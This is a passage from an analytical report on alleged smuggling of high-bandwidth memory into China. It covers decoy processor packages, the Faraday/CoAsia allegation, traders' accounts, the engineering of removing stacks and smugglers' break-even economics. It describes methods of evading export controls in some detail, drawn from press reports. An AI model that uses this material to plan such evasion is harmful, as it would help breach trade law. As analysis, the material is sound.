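Faraday had been building this line of work well before the United States restricted HBM. In September 2023, Faraday Technology (2023) announced a service for 2.5D packaging, which places dies side by side on an interposer, and 3D packaging, which stacks them. Its partners were the Taiwanese chip manufacturer UMC and several packaging firms in Taiwan. Taipei Times (2024) reported in April 2024 that Faraday had won its first AI project at the end of 2023 and expected AI-related work to bring in a high single-digit percentage of its 2024 revenue. Demand for 2.5D packaging was driving the growth, and the company expected more in 2025 as further AI chips entered mass production.

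Faraday therefore predicted growth from packaging more than seven months before BIS published the HBM rule. Its 2025 results grew as predicted, but by much more than the forecast implied. If the middle quarters of 2024 resembled the first and last, the company's revenue that year was about NT$11 billion, and a high single-digit share of that is less than NT$1.1 billion. The increase in the first quarter of 2025 alone was four times as large. Faraday must have won far more business than it expected, or business of a different kind.

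One possible explanation is a packaging project between Faraday Technology and Kiwimoore, a Chinese company founded in 2021 that designs networking chips for AI systems. In an October 2024 press release, *Faraday and Kiwimoore Succeed in 2.5D Packaging Project for Mass Production*, Faraday announced that the platform they developed had entered mass production. Kiwimoore supplied dies for high-speed input and output and for processing network traffic, while Faraday integrated the design, bought the components and planned production. Kiwimoore's chief executive, Mochen Tien, credited Faraday with securing a stable supply of interposers and HBM.

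This was lawful when the companies announced it, and a firm secretly trading memory would have been unlikely to advertise its strengths. An outsider could also mistake a networking chip for a decoy. If Kiwimoore's product went into volume production in late 2024, deliveries in early 2025 would produce much the same rise in revenue that Patel and colleagues found suspicious.

But the press release also shows that Faraday was already buying HBM for a Chinese customer shortly before the controls arrived. It had the suppliers and packaging arrangements that a decoy scheme would need. From the end of December, Faraday's supplier might have needed an American licence for the loose stacks, even if they were for a genuine product. The press release doesn't identify the memory's generation, its distributor or the packaging firm, and Patel and colleagues did not mention Kiwimoore in their allegation.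 It is unclear whether the press release and the allegation concern the same chips, and this is probably the most useful question Faraday could answer.

### The denials

Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei, according to TechRadar. Its president, Steve Wang, also told the Taipei Times that nobody could recover an HBM unit by desoldering it, an engineering claim that has to be checked against other evidence.

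The denial, as reported by TechRadar, doesn't contradict most of the alleged supply chain. Faraday could have bought HBM2E from CoAsia, had SPIL package it and shipped it to China without breaking any rules, and Patel and colleagues themselves thought the shipments were technically allowed. The statement about Huawei doesn't resolve much either, because a trading company could have bought the packages and resold the memory, and the allegation was only that "Chinese companies" could recover it. Faraday could have answered more fully by naming the chip and a customer who used it, although design firms often have to keep their clients' products confidential.

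Patel and colleagues included no reply from CoAsia, SPIL or Samsung with the allegation. Of the three, SPIL would have known the most about the product, because a packaging firm has to know the layout of the die, the number of stacks and the solder that joins them. It would not necessarily have known the end customer's plans.

### Had the flow stopped?

By September 2025 SemiAnalysis believed that the trade through CoAsia and Faraday was over. Patel and colleagues based this on revenue "returning to normal", and credited their private disclosure in January and their later public article with ending the trade. They added that HBM smuggling might be continuing through other sources.

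Like the rise, the fall in revenue is weak evidence because it is only a change in a total. Revenue can also fall after a company delivers a large order for a genuine product. Faraday's spring forecast fits either explanation. The company expected its revenue for the first half of 2025 to exceed its revenue for all of 2024, but this did not imply continued growth. On the estimate of NT$11 billion for 2024, it needed only about NT$3.6 billion in the second quarter, less than half of what it had earned in the first.

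The claim that exposure ended the trade is also hard to test. In mid-April, more than two months after the private disclosure, Patel and colleagues were still describing CoAsia's revenue as exploding, so the disclosure had no quick effect. The public article might have had one, but even a sudden stop would not show that the allegation was right, because an innocent company could also drop a product after analysts publicly linked it to smuggling. SemiAnalysis also had an interest in believing that its reporting had worked.

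TechRadar notes that in February 2026 AI Frontiers still described the problem of packaged HBM as apparently contained. If so, it was contained only at one pair of companies. The traders who spoke to The Information described a growing business.

### The smugglers' account

The Information's reporters spoke to smugglers, Huawei customers and other people familiar with Huawei's supply chain, according to *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (Stan, 2026). TechRadar describes the central figure as a man in his forties who speaks Chinese and Korean and has a background in the Korean chip industry. He owns a chip design firm that produces the cheap processors that make the scheme possible, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM*.

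The firm appears to be an ordinary business. Its server processors are so weak that no data centre would buy them, but they give it a reason to order HBM in volume. This arrangement is simpler than the one alleged in 2025, because the smuggler doesn't have to persuade an established design-service firm to take part. He is a customer of both the memory supplier and the packaging firm, and each sees a company ordering parts for its own product.

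The least convincing part of the story is how such a firm obtains HBM3E. 서 (2026), in *韓 HBM 없으면 中 AI칩 못 만든다”…밀수업자들 기상천외한 수법까지*, the fullest of the Korean follow-up articles, notes that HBM is scarce worldwide. Large accelerator makers reserve much of the output in advance, so a small firm whose processors nobody buys should be among the last to get any. It might buy through a distributor, pay well above the contract price, or order quantities too small to attract attention. 서 does not explain which, but the method affects how large the trade can be, because a firm that relies on small orders can't supply Huawei's customers on a large scale.

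Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia bond the memory to the processor. The finished packages go to Hong Kong under the processor's export code. Stan reports that couriers and daily commuters then take them into mainland China in luggage and car boots. Workshops there remove the stacks with heat and throw the processors away. Many stacks crack or warp because, according to 서, technicians heat them too quickly or for too long.

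Using couriers is odd for a supposedly legal export. The American rule treats Hong Kong like the mainland, so the exporter gains nothing under it by hiding the package for the last few kilometres. The smugglers may want to avoid Chinese taxes and customs inspections, or to keep the buyers' names out of shipping records. Whatever the reason, people confident of their paperwork would have been more likely to use ordinary freight.

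Carrying the packages by hand would not limit the trade much. If a suitcase held 200 packages with four stacks each, one traveller could bring in 800 stacks, enough for 100 eight-stack accelerators if none of the stacks broke. Even if half of them broke, a few dozen trips a week would supply a substantial business. How much memory the smuggler can buy and how skilled the workshops are would be more likely to limit it.

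### The price of a stack

A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that an HBM3E unit sells in China for about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If "several hundred" means $400 to $800, the price rose five- to tenfold. An AI chip usually needs six to eight stacks (한, 2026, *삼성·SK HBM, 중국서 4000달러에 거래"…미국 수출통제 뚫은 밀수 시장*), so the memory alone would cost $24,000 to $32,000 per chip.

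The $4,000 figure comes from one person, who makes a living from these sales and benefits if buyers accept it as the going rate. It has some outside support, since Reuters' sources also described steep mark-ups in October. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis predicted that China would run out of foreign HBM and face a shortage by the end of that year, and noted that Beijing had asked Washington to relax the HBM controls during trade talks. If that forecast was roughly right, one would expect a steep rise in price over the following year.

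The higher the resale price, the more broken stacks a smuggler can absorb. Suppose a smuggler spends C on each stack, including the purchase, a share of the decoy processor and its packaging, transport and removal. If each working stack sells for P, the smuggler breaks even when a fraction C/P of the stacks survives. With C at an assumed $1,000 and P at $4,000, one stack in four has to survive. With P at $600, the smuggler would lose money even if every stack survived.

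This would explain why traders took up a wasteful technique in 2026, but it makes the 2025 allegation harder to explain. Chinese buyers had just finished stockpiling before the deadline, HBM2E was an old product, and there is no sign that it sold for anything like ten times its normal price. Someone would have had to pay for the dies, the packaging and the broken stacks out of a much smaller margin. Huawei or another large buyer might have done so because it expected a shortage, and weak solder would have reduced the losses. Even so, the commercial case for decoys was far weaker in early 2025 than it became later.

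If HBM3E was being traded in China in the autumn of 2025, as the broker recalled, some of it had arrived by a route other than the one SemiAnalysis thought it had closed, since CoAsia's alleged shipments consisted of HBM2E. The HBM3E may have come from stock bought before the controls, but that stock was mostly of older generations.

### Huawei's request to its customers

서 reports that the buyers of the smuggled memory are mainly Huawei's customers. People familiar with Huawei's supply chain said that the company had asked some clients ordering its AI chips to find their own HBM, because it could not buy what it needed from the Korean makers. Presumably these clients then hand the stacks over to be packaged with Huawei's processors. The clients would bear the cost of any damaged stacks, and Huawei's name would not appear on the purchase.

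Huawei has also told some customers that its next flagship accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, will use Samsung and SK Hynix memory. It describes the chip as twice as powerful as its existing product. Stan writes that the chip will run "largely" on Korean memory, while 서 writes that a considerable part of its memory will be Korean. The difference is small, but "largely" implies a majority, and a considerable part could be less.

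If Huawei did say this, it is the best indication in The Information's reporting that the company expects a sizeable flow of memory. Huawei mostly stockpiled HBM2E, and a new flagship needs newer memory, so the company would have to be counting on stacks that reached China after the controls.

This reading calls for caution because customers may trust Korean memory more than CXMT's first HBM3E, which gives a salesperson an incentive to promise it. A company with a reliable supply also wouldn't ask its customers to find their own. The two statements fit together best if Huawei has designed the 960DT to accept Korean stacks, hopes to use them, and does not know how many it will get. 서 reports no comment from Huawei on either point.

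### The memory makers' replies

Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules. SK Hynix added that it had not supplied Huawei since American restrictions took effect in 2020. One report says SK Hynix referred specifically to American and South Korean controls.

These statements can be true even if the smugglers' account is accurate. In that account, both companies sell to a design firm outside China that has a product to show them, and neither sells anything to Huawei or anyone else in China. The companies would have addressed the allegation more directly by saying how they vet small customers and whether they check that a processor can use the memory its designer orders.

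In 2024 TSMC's chips turned up in Huawei products, and the United States investigated TSMC and then ordered it to stop exporting AI chips to China. 한 reports The Information's view that Samsung and SK Hynix could face similar scrutiny if their memory appears in Chinese accelerators, even if they never sold it there. This risk makes either company unlikely to volunteer public evidence that one of its customers diverted memory.

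### How far one account confirms the other

The method is almost the same in both accounts, but the details differ:

| | Analysts, April 2025 | Traders, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Samsung HBM2E | Samsung and SK Hynix HBM, including HBM3E |
| Decoy | Cheap 16-nanometre die | Weak server processor |
| Who orders the package | Faraday, a listed design-service firm | A design firm that a smuggler owns |
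| Who assembles it | SPIL, in Taiwan | Unnamed firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia |
| Who gets the memory | Unnamed Chinese companies | Mainly Huawei's customers |

The later account makes the general method more credible, but it does not show that Faraday used it. There is no known connection between the smuggler's firm and the people, memory or decade-old process involved in the earlier decoy. A reader could reasonably believe the traders and remain undecided about the companies named in 2025.

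The two accounts are also not fully independent. SemiAnalysis described the technique online in April 2025, and anyone in the business could have read it. Some traders may have got the idea there and still be describing what they do. Someone who wanted to impress a reporter could also have just repeated the story, but this is less likely because the traders' accounts include details that were not in the SemiAnalysis article, such as the commuters, the cracked stacks and the crowding of the route.

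The witnesses also differ in what they could know. The owner of the design firm could describe his own supply chain from end to end, but not anyone else's. The broker knew prices in Shenzhen and did not need to know how the memory got there. Huawei's customers could report what Huawei had told them, which is good evidence of the request but not of the smuggling. SemiAnalysis was better placed to learn who was buying from whom in Taiwan than what happened in a Chinese workshop. It also openly argues for stricter controls, and reports of a dramatic loophole support that argument.

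The traders' motives are less obvious. They admitted to conduct that could lead to prosecution, which people don't usually invent, though anonymity made admitting it less risky. The broker, who is in their twenties, rejects the word "smuggler" and told The Information that the work was a contribution to the motherland. A smuggler who orders memory from South Korea was more pessimistic. According to 서, he said that several others now used his route, which made discovery more likely, and that he expected tougher enforcement by South Korea and the United States. He plans to sell most of his stake in his company next year. He probably owns the design firm, since he has a company to sell. Someone looking for a buyer has reason to make the business sound profitable, but not to tell a reporter that it is increasingly likely to be discovered.

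The articles by 서, 한, Stan and Tom's Hardware all retell The Information's reporting, which Stan says The Next Web had not verified. TechRadar usefully connects this reporting to the 2025 allegation, but it also relies on The Information for all the events of 2026. These articles therefore amount to one source for judging the smugglers' claims.

Neither account cites a seized package, a shipping record or a named buyer. TechRadar complained that The Information gave no shipment volumes or failure rates, and Stan reports that The Information called the full extent of the smuggling unclear. The only firm number is the price, which is a poor guide to how much memory is being smuggled. A price of $4,000 shows that buyers want far more HBM than they can get. If smugglers were meeting a large part of that demand, competition between them should have started to push the price down.

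## Engineering evidence on removing and reusing a memory stack

A decoy scheme is profitable only if enough stacks survive removal. In 2025, Faraday's president, Steve Wang, said in a statement quoted by TechRadar that "it is impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering." The traders of 2026 say that workshops in Shenzhen do it, with heavy losses. Both could be right if they are talking about different packages. Melting the solder probably won't free a stack from a normally built package, but someone could build a package that comes apart much more easily.

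### What holds a stack in place

The microbumps under a stack are far smaller than the solder joints on an ordinary circuit board. *Occamy* (2025) describes a research processor with two HBM2E stacks, which connect to the interposer through copper pillars 15 micrometres wide. The joints between that interposer and the circuit board are about 20 times as wide.

Packaging firms normally fill the gaps between the microbumps with underfill, a liquid epoxy resin that hardens in place. Silicon expands less than copper or plastic when heated, so temperature changes strain the joints. *Effect of Wafer Level Underfill on the Microbump Reliability* explains that underfill greatly reduces this strain in conventional packages. Once hardened, the resin may soften with heat but does not melt again as solder does, so it still holds a stack to the interposer after every microbump under the stack has melted.

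Many packages also have moulding compound, a hard plastic, around the dies. The materials society ASM International says the compound steadies the joints near the edges and corners and keeps out moisture, but is a real challenge for engineers who open packages to look for faults. A smuggler doesn't need to preserve the processor, but has to remove the memory intact.

Wang's statement is therefore probably correct if it means that desoldering alone cannot free a stack from hardened underfill. If the technicians Stan describes only soften the solder and lift off the memory, either the packages have no ordinary underfill or the technicians are tearing stacks out of the resin, which would explain many of the cracks. The traders may also have left out part of the process.

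### A package built to come apart

The weak, low-temperature solder that Patel and colleagues suspected could help because a stack also has solder joints inside it, between the DRAM dies, and heat that melts the joints underneath can soften those too. Solder that melts sooner would free the stack before the internal joints were at risk. The newest generation will have the same weakness, as the title of Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* indicates. (Hybrid bonding joins copper directly to copper, without solder.)

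But weak solder does not loosen the resin, so someone who wanted the memory to come off easily would also have to leave out the underfill or choose one that can be loosened. Patel and colleagues may have had something like this in mind, since they mentioned solder only as an example and described the packaging as extremely loose.

A smuggler would lose little by leaving out the underfill, the resin that protects the joints through years of heating and cooling, because a decoy only has to survive one journey. The trade magazine Semiconductor Digest describes a study of stacked-die packages without underfill in which engineers found a broken connection, probably in the microbumps between the HBM and the interposer. We can't tell from one fault how fragile such packages are, but a customer who planned to run the processor would still want underfill.

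Low-temperature solder is weaker evidence of intent if its location in the package is unknown. Occamy, a genuine research chip, combined HBM2E with a processor that is weak by the American measure, and used low-temperature solder to join the interposer to the circuit board. The processor performs 768 billion 64-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 49, far below the lowest American threshold of 1,600. An investigator would have to find the solder directly under the memory stacks, preferably with no resin around it, for it to be good evidence of the package's purpose.

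### A measured comparison from particle detectors

No one appears to have published measurements of how often HBM stacks survive removal from their packages. TechRadar, citing the Seoul Economic Daily, reports that failure rates are high but gives no figure.

The closest measured comparison comes from particle physics. The Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland built pixel detectors for the CMS experiment at the CERN laboratory, joining each readout chip to a silicon sensor through thousands of tiny bumps of indium, a soft metal. The team removed faulty chips and attached new ones. König, Hörmann and colleagues report in *Building CMS Pixel Barrel Detectur Modules* that 60 of 71 replacement chips (about 85%) were good. The results were either excellent, with fewer than 12 bad connections per chip, or very poor, with about 1,000 bad connections out of 4,160. On one module, the team replaced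 all 16 chips with almost perfect results.

This is good evidence against the broadest version of Wang's claim, because it shows that people can separate thousands of tiny joints and leave the surface underneath fit for another chip. But the 85% figure measures how well the new chips worked, so it isn't an estimate for salvaged HBM. The removed chips were already faulty, so nobody needed to know whether they had survived. A smuggler cares only about the removed part, which for HBM is a tall stack of dies instead of a single chip.

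The detector team also made its repairs before adding any glue. *Development of an Indium Bump Bond Process for Silicon Pixel Detectors*, an account of the same programme, says a module could not be repaired once it was glued to its base plate. The glue was not underfill, so the parallel is loose, but it suggests that a skilled laboratory's success depended on how much of the assembly was not yet glued. The same account says replacement chips were expected to have more bad connections than chips attached the first time, and the team tried to avoid repairs.

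### How removal damages a stack

A stack must be designed to withstand some reheating, because attaching it to the interposer and mounting the finished package both heat it. 한 notes that removing it safely takes precise skill. Earlier heating also matters, because the stress inside a package depends partly on its whole thermal history, as Do, Wee and colleagues (2026) note in *Thermal Management and Reliability Engineering of Advanced HBM Packages*.

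Cracking is the most obvious failure, and a crack in one die can ruin the whole stack. Uneven heating makes neighbouring materials expand by different amounts, which concentrates stress at the corners of the dies. A technician who pulls on the stack before it is free also bends the thin, brittle silicon. Moisture can separate the layers, because resin absorbs water from the air and sudden heating can turn that water to steam. Manufacturers check for weak adhesion with humidity and stress tests, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM Options Increase As AI Demand Soars*.

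Warping is harder to predict. Underfill shrinks as it hardens, which leaves stress in the package. The review *Recent Advances in Performance-Driven Multiscale Strategies for Epoxy-Based Underfill Materials* describes work by Zhou and colleagues on a package that flattened as it cooled and then bent the other way before it reached room temperature. A package that looks flat can therefore contain stresses that balance each other, and reheating it or removing part of it upsets that balance. A stack that is curved after removal may not touch all of its contacts on a new interposer.

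Do and colleagues explain that each die and bonding layer adds to a stack's bending, so tall stacks are harder to keep flat. HBM3E stacks can have 12 DRAM dies, while HBM2E stacks typically have no more than eight. Other things being equal, the HBM3E that traders described in 2026 should be harder to remove intact than the HBM2E in the 2025 allegation.

The contacts under the base die can fail even if the silicon survives. Solder may separate unevenly, leaving too little on one contact and enough on another to touch its neighbour, or the metal pad may tear away from the die. HBM has some spare data connections, but they can't make up for widespread damage. If HBM behaved like the detector chips, most removed stacks would be either nearly perfect or obviously ruined, which would make them easier to sort. However, the detectors use indium bumps on a flat sensor, so they may be a poor guide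 to HBM.

Heat can also make memory cells worse at holding data. A DRAM cell stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the memory has to refresh it many times a second. If overheating makes some cells leak faster, they may lose their data before the next refresh. Spare cells and error correction can hide a few of these faults. A weak cell may also work when cool and fail only when the accelerator is hot. There seems to be no public measurement of how often removal causes this kind of damage in HBM.

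The most worrying faults for a buyer are those that develop later. A partly cracked joint can still carry a signal, so the stack might pass a test on the day of sale and fail after months in a data centre. Do and colleagues describe how such damage can grow. When layers begin to separate, the gap traps heat, and the higher temperature adds stress that widens the crack. A cavity in a solder joint has a similar effect because it forces the current through less metal, which heats up and loses more atoms.

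Do and colleagues conclude that no single measurement of heat flow, adhesion or electrical resistance is enough to judge long-term reliability. They recommend combining several tests, including repeated heating and cooling, electrical loading and warping measurements. A workshop seems unlikely to run all these tests on every stack it sells.

### What a buyer needs before reuse

A buyer has to find out which stacks work. A useful test would write and read all of the memory at full speed, including when it is hot, which requires a reliable connection to thousands of exposed microbumps. Memory makers have equipment for testing bare stacks, and a large chip company may too, but a small workshop probably doesn't. The traders' account does not make clear who tests the memory or whether the broker's price of about $4,000 is for a tested stack.

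Anyone reusing the stack must also restore its contacts and remove leftover solder and resin. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *What Goes Wrong In Advanced Packages*, a particle only nanometres across may be harmless on an ordinary flat chip but cause many problems between two bonded chips. Damage to the top of the stack can also interfere with cooling, because the top must make good contact with the cooling plate it shares with the processor.

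A working, clean stack is still useless without a compatible processor. HBM2E and HBM3E both have 1,024 data connections, but HBM2E divides them into eight independent channels and HBM3E into 16, so a processor designed only for HBM2E cannot use an HBM3E stack even if it is about the right size. Capacity also varies within a generation. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* examines a Micron HBM3E stack with 12 DRAM dies and 36 gigabytes, while an eight-die stack usually has 24 gigabytes. An accelerator maker would much prefer a uniform batch to a mix of stacks from several smugglers.

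Huawei can deal with much of this problem when it designs a processor. If it has planned the Ascend 960DT around particular Samsung and SK Hynix stacks, as its reported remarks to customers suggest, buyers know which parts to look for. Future memory may be less interchangeable. In *Scaling the Memory Wall*, Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) describe a move to custom base dies with HBM4, including work by Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI. A stack whose base die suits only Nvidia's processor would be of little use to Huawei, even if it were removed undamaged.

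### One bad stack in an accelerator

Most of the financial risk comes when the buyer has the memory mounted in a new package. The packaging firm bonds six to eight stacks beside an expensive processor and normally seals them in resin. If one stack then fails, the firm can't easily replace it, because the new underfill holds it as firmly as underfill in its first package would have. Even with new parts, packaging HBM on silicon interposers involves yield risk and high scrap costs, according to Shah, an analyst quoted by Design & Reuse.

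If an accelerator needs eight stacks and each has the same independent chance of working after assembly, the chance that all eight work is the chance for one stack raised to the eighth power. Chances multiply in the same way for the layers within a stack. Eight stacks cost $32,000 at the Shenzhen price, so the average memory cost per working accelerator is $32,000 divided by the chance that all eight work.

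| Chance that each stack works | Chance that all eight work | Memory cost per working accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | about $35,000 |
| 95% | 66% | about $48,000 |
| 90% | 43% | about $74,000 |

These figures exclude the processors and packaging that the buyer also loses. The loss may be smaller if the accelerator maker can switch off a bad stack and sell the chip with less memory. Faults may also cluster, since one careless workshop can damage a whole batch, and more of the other packages would then be fault-free. But a buyer who cannot tell a stack that is 99% likely to work from one that is 90% likely to work still risks large losses, and careful testing could be worth thousands of dollars per accelerator.

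### How many stacks must survive

A smuggler breaks even when the share of stacks that survive equals the full cost per stack shipped divided by the resale price. There is no sourced figure for the full cost, so the table shows a range of assumptions.

| Full cost per stack shipped | Resale price $500 | Resale price $2,000 | Resale price $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 100% | 25% | 12.5% |
| $1,000 | cannot break even | 50% | 25% |
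| $2,000 | cannot break even | 100% | 50% |
| $3,000 | cannot break even | cannot break even | 75% |

Wang spoke in 2025, when even HBM3E apparently sold for several hundred dollars in China. If Wang meant that nobody could recover HBM profitably, the claim was reasonable at that price but is much less convincing at $4,000.

The calculation also gives a rough check on the traders' story. If half the stacks break and the trade is still profitable, the full cost per stack must be below $2,000. A smuggler who had to outbid large accelerator makers for scarce HBM3E might pay more than that for the memory alone. So either the smuggler has a fairly cheap source or the workshops lose fewer stacks than the reports imply.

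Failures after assembly raise the survival rate the smuggler needs to break even. If 5% of stacks are expected to fail this way, a buyer can expect only about two-thirds of eight-stack accelerators to work. A buyer willing to pay $4,000 for a perfectly reliable stack might then offer about $2,650, or less if the lost processors are counted. At a cost of $1,000, the break-even survival rate would rise from 25% to about 38%. The broker's $4,000 may already include such a discount.

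Workshops have a strong reason to improve. At $4,000 a stack, saving ten more of every hundred shipped brings in another $40,000. Even if workshops lose many stacks in the autumn of 2026, they may lose fewer a year later, particularly if the people who order the packages can choose how firmly the packaging firm attaches the memory.

Even when the trade is profitable, breakage sharply reduces the number of accelerators China can equip through it. Ten thousand intact stacks would equip 1,250 accelerators with eight stacks each. If half the stacks broke during removal, the rest would equip 625. If 5% of the remaining stacks then failed after assembly, only about 415 of those accelerators would have all eight stacks working.

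## Memory taken from imported AI accelerators

China already has millions of foreign-made HBM stacks inside accelerators that companies bought or smuggled in to run AI models. A workshop that can remove memory from a decoy chip could try the same with an Nvidia chip, but there is almost no evidence that anyone does. No published report in English, Chinese or Korean appears to describe a workshop removing HBM from an H20, H200, A100 or AMD accelerator for resale. The closest reports describe people repairing accelerators, rebuilding servers around used ones, or taking apart gaming cards, which contain a different kind of memory.

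### What the workshops do

The best first-hand account is *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) by GamersNexus, an American hardware-review outlet that travelled through Asia to interview traders, users and repairers. It found independent repair shops in China that salvage silicon components from the dead circuit boards of banned GPUs (graphics processors, the type of chip in most accelerators) and modify them by hand. "Silicon components" could include HBM stacks, but it more likely means whole GPU packages and the separate memory chips on gaming cards, as some gaming cards are also banned. Moving an A100 package from a dead board to a working one also saves its HBM, which stays attached to the processor.

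Other accounts of the repair trade are second-hand. Notebookcheck's *Gray-market repairs for banned Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs surge in China* reports that Shenzhen workshops charge up to $2,800 a card, and that failures are rising because owners run the chips at full capacity. Shilov's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* draws on Reuters and reports up to 500 repairs a month. The workshops usually replace fans and can diagnose faults in the memory or the circuit board. Diagnosing a memory fault doesn't require removing a stack, and Shilov doesn't report that anyone removed one.

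Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* relays a report by the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes that companies were stripping down A100s and H100s and rebuilding them into cheap systems for running models. The word "stripped" in some headlines is misleading because the buyers wanted Nvidia's processors and software as well as the memory, so separating the memory from the processors would have defeated the purpose.

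The rest is speculation based on incentives. AI Frontiers argues that the American controls encourage people to extract memory from finished chips, but the only case it cites is the alleged Taiwanese decoy scheme. In the accounts by Stan and 한, the traders of 2026 did not mention accelerators as a source, but they were describing their own business and might not know about someone else's.

### Gaming cards and GDDR memory

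HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína trükkös módszerrel kerüli meg a HBM-tilalmat* (2026), a Hungarian news item on the decoy trade, reports that the shortage has led workshops in China to take apart Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming cards and build their GPUs and memory into AI accelerators. The memory in these cards isn't HBM, and the item gives no source for the claim, so it is second-hand at best.

The RTX 5090 uses GDDR7 memory, which comes as separate chips soldered onto the circuit board around the GPU. There is no interposer and no microbumps, so removing a chip is routine for a good repair shop. A GDDR7 chip moves about 112 gigabytes per second and covers around 170 square millimetres, a density of roughly 0.7 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. This is well below the threshold of 2 in 3A090.c, so the removed chip doesn't count as HBM under American rules.

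A 5090 is worth taking apart mainly for its GPU. In mid-November, a trader in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics market told 中国证券报 (*高端显卡价格跳水？*, 2026) that a card cost about 51,000 yuan, or $7,100 at 7.2 yuan to the dollar. It had cost a little over 20,000 yuan at the start of the year and more than 60,000 in October. Workshops can profit by moving the parts to a board better suited to a server.

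GDDR can serve as an AI chip's main memory. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s New China AI Chip Reportedly Ditches TSMC’s CoWoS, HBM* (2025) describes a planned Nvidia chip for China that would use GDDR7 and cost over 30% less than the H20. But Patel and colleagues consider such memory too slow for leading language models or for serving them at scale. The 5090 reports therefore show that China has a busy trade in salvaged parts and skilled people to do the work, but not that those people can detach an HBM stack from an interposer.

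### Which chips could supply stacks

The H20 is the most plentiful potential source of salvaged memory. Nvidia cut its computing power to comply with earlier American limits but kept a large, fast memory. Wang estimated in *Mapping China's HBM Advances* that China had obtained more than a million H20s by spring 2025, most with HBM3 and some reportedly with HBM3E. TechInsights' *SK hynix H5VG7HMD83X020R D1z 16 Gb HBM3 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* found six 16-gigabyte HBM3 stacks, 96 gigabytes in all, in a package from the same Hopper family. The standard H20 also has 96 gigabytes, so it presumably uses the same configuration.

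H200s are much scarcer. Washington approved exports, but Chinese customs blocked the chips for months, and ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries only in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. Fadilpasic (2026), in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*, described the shipments as small in September. Smuggled chips add to these numbers. Ferreira (2026), in *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, measures that trade in dollars, which isn't enough to work out how many chips of each type arrived.

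| Chip | Working stacks | Memory | Number in China | Chinese chip that might use the stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, A800 | 5 | HBM2 (40 GB version) or HBM2E (80 GB version) | Unknown | Huawei Ascend 910B or 910C, for HBM2E |
| Nvidia H100, H800 | 5 | Mostly HBM3 | Unknown | A chip designed for HBM3 |
| Nvidia H20 | 6 | HBM3, some HBM3E | Over 1 million by spring 2025 | A chip designed for HBM3 or HBM3E |
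| Nvidia H200 | 6 | HBM3E | Few licensed; smuggled number unknown | Possibly the Ascend 960DT |
| Nvidia B300 | 8 | HBM3E | Unknown | Possibly the Ascend 960DT |
| AMD MI308 | 8 | HBM3 | Unknown | A chip designed for HBM3 |

The A100 is the best match for chips Huawei already makes. Wang writes that the 910B mainly uses four HBM2E stacks and the 910C eight. Each of those stacks holds 16 gigabytes, the same as the stacks in an 80-gigabyte A100. Biren's BR100, a Chinese accelerator launched in 2022, also uses four HBM2E stacks. A stack of the right generation and capacity may still not work.

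The H20's memory is newer and far more abundant, but it does not fit the 910C. A million H20s hold about six million stacks. If every stack survived removal and Huawei had a compatible processor, they would equip 750,000 eight-stack accelerators, about three times as many as Epoch AI thinks Chinese-made HBM can support in 2026. If half the stacks broke, Huawei would need the memory from nearly three H20s for each new accelerator.

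Moving memory from H20s to 910Cs would usually leave China as a whole worse off. An H20 is slow at arithmetic but good at decode, the stage limited by memory bandwidth, and breaking half the stacks would destroy half of that bandwidth. China would gain some computing power, since a 910C does more arithmetic than an H20, but it would lose chips that already run Nvidia's software. An individual owner might still do it if the memory sold for more than the chip.

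### Whole chip or parts

An owner earns more by selling a working chip whole if its price exceeds n × P × s, where n is the number of stacks, P is the price of a working stack and s is the share of stacks that survive removal. At the Shenzhen broker's price of $4,000 a stack, the memory from a six-stack chip brings in $12,000 if half the stacks survive and $24,000 if they all do, before the cost of removing and testing them.

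A survival rate of half may be optimistic, because genuine accelerators have underfill around their microbumps and were not designed to be taken apart. If only one stack in ten survived, a six-stack chip would yield an average of $2,400 worth of memory.

The $4,000 price is also for HBM3E. There is no public Chinese price for salvaged HBM3 or HBM2E, which should normally sell for less. There seems to be no recent Chinese price for a single working H20 or H200 either, so the comparison has to rely on other figures.

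A100 and B300 chip prices can be estimated from server prices. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* cites Financial Times interviews in which traders said in June 2026 that A100 servers had tripled in price since late 2025, to as much as 600,000 yuan. That is about $10,400 per chip if the server holds eight, the usual number in a large server. Shalev (2026), in *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen*, cites the Washington Post's finding in November that an eight-chip B300 server cost $3 million to $3.4 million, up from $2 million two months before. That is $375,000 to $425,000 per chip. These per-chip figures somewhat overstate the value of the chips, because a server also contains other processors and memory.

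The nearest figure for the H20 is the $10,000 to $12,000 that Reuters reported in May 2025. The last two columns of the table show the price per stack above which stripping a working chip would earn more than selling it whole.

| Chip | Price per working chip | Break-even stack price, half survive | Break-even stack price, all survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (June 2026) | about $10,400 | about $4,200 | about $2,100 |
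| H20 (May 2025) | $10,000–12,000 | $3,300–4,000 | $1,700–2,000 |
| B300 (November 2026) | $375,000–425,000 | $94,000–106,000 | $47,000–53,000 |

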